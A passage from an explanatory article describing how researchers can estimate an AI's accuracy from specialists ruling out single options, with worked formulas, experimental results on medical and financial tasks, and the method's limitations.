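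The AI never chooses the diagnosis she has ruled out when it is right, and it chooses that diagnosis a quarter of the time when it is wrong. An AI that misdiagnoses 20% of patients should therefore choose a ruled-out diagnosis for 5% of them. Researchers can reverse this calculation to find the AI's accuracy. If there are *K* options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in a share *q* of cases, its accuracy is (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2). With five options and a share of 95%, the accuracy is 4 × 0.95 − 3, or 80%.

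Ruling out one option gives researchers less information than a full answer, so they need more cases. In this example, they would need 475 rulings to match the precision of 100 full answers. On a set of medical exam questions, rulings alone gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured with all the answers. The method did badly with 16 options and only 496 financial reports. It estimated 11%, with a typical error of about 16 points, while full answers gave 19%. Yin and colleagues also used the rulings to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed several designed by people.

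No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the rulings by computer from the known answers, so every ruling was correct. Real specialists would have to recognise every case that belongs to their field, which they can't always do. A cardiologist looking at an ECG, for example, may rule out a weak heart that a neural network can detect. If specialists in the five-diagnosis example wrongly ruled out their own field's diagnosis in 10% of the cases where it was right, an AI that was right 80% of the time would appear to be right only about 73% of the time, because the method would count some of its correct answers as mistakes.

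The method also needs a complete list of options, which the minister's plan doesn't have. Engineers could list the known ways a dam can fail and ask a geologist, a hydrologist and a concrete specialist to rule out those in their fields. Even if all three did so correctly, the dam could still fail in a way that isn't on the list.
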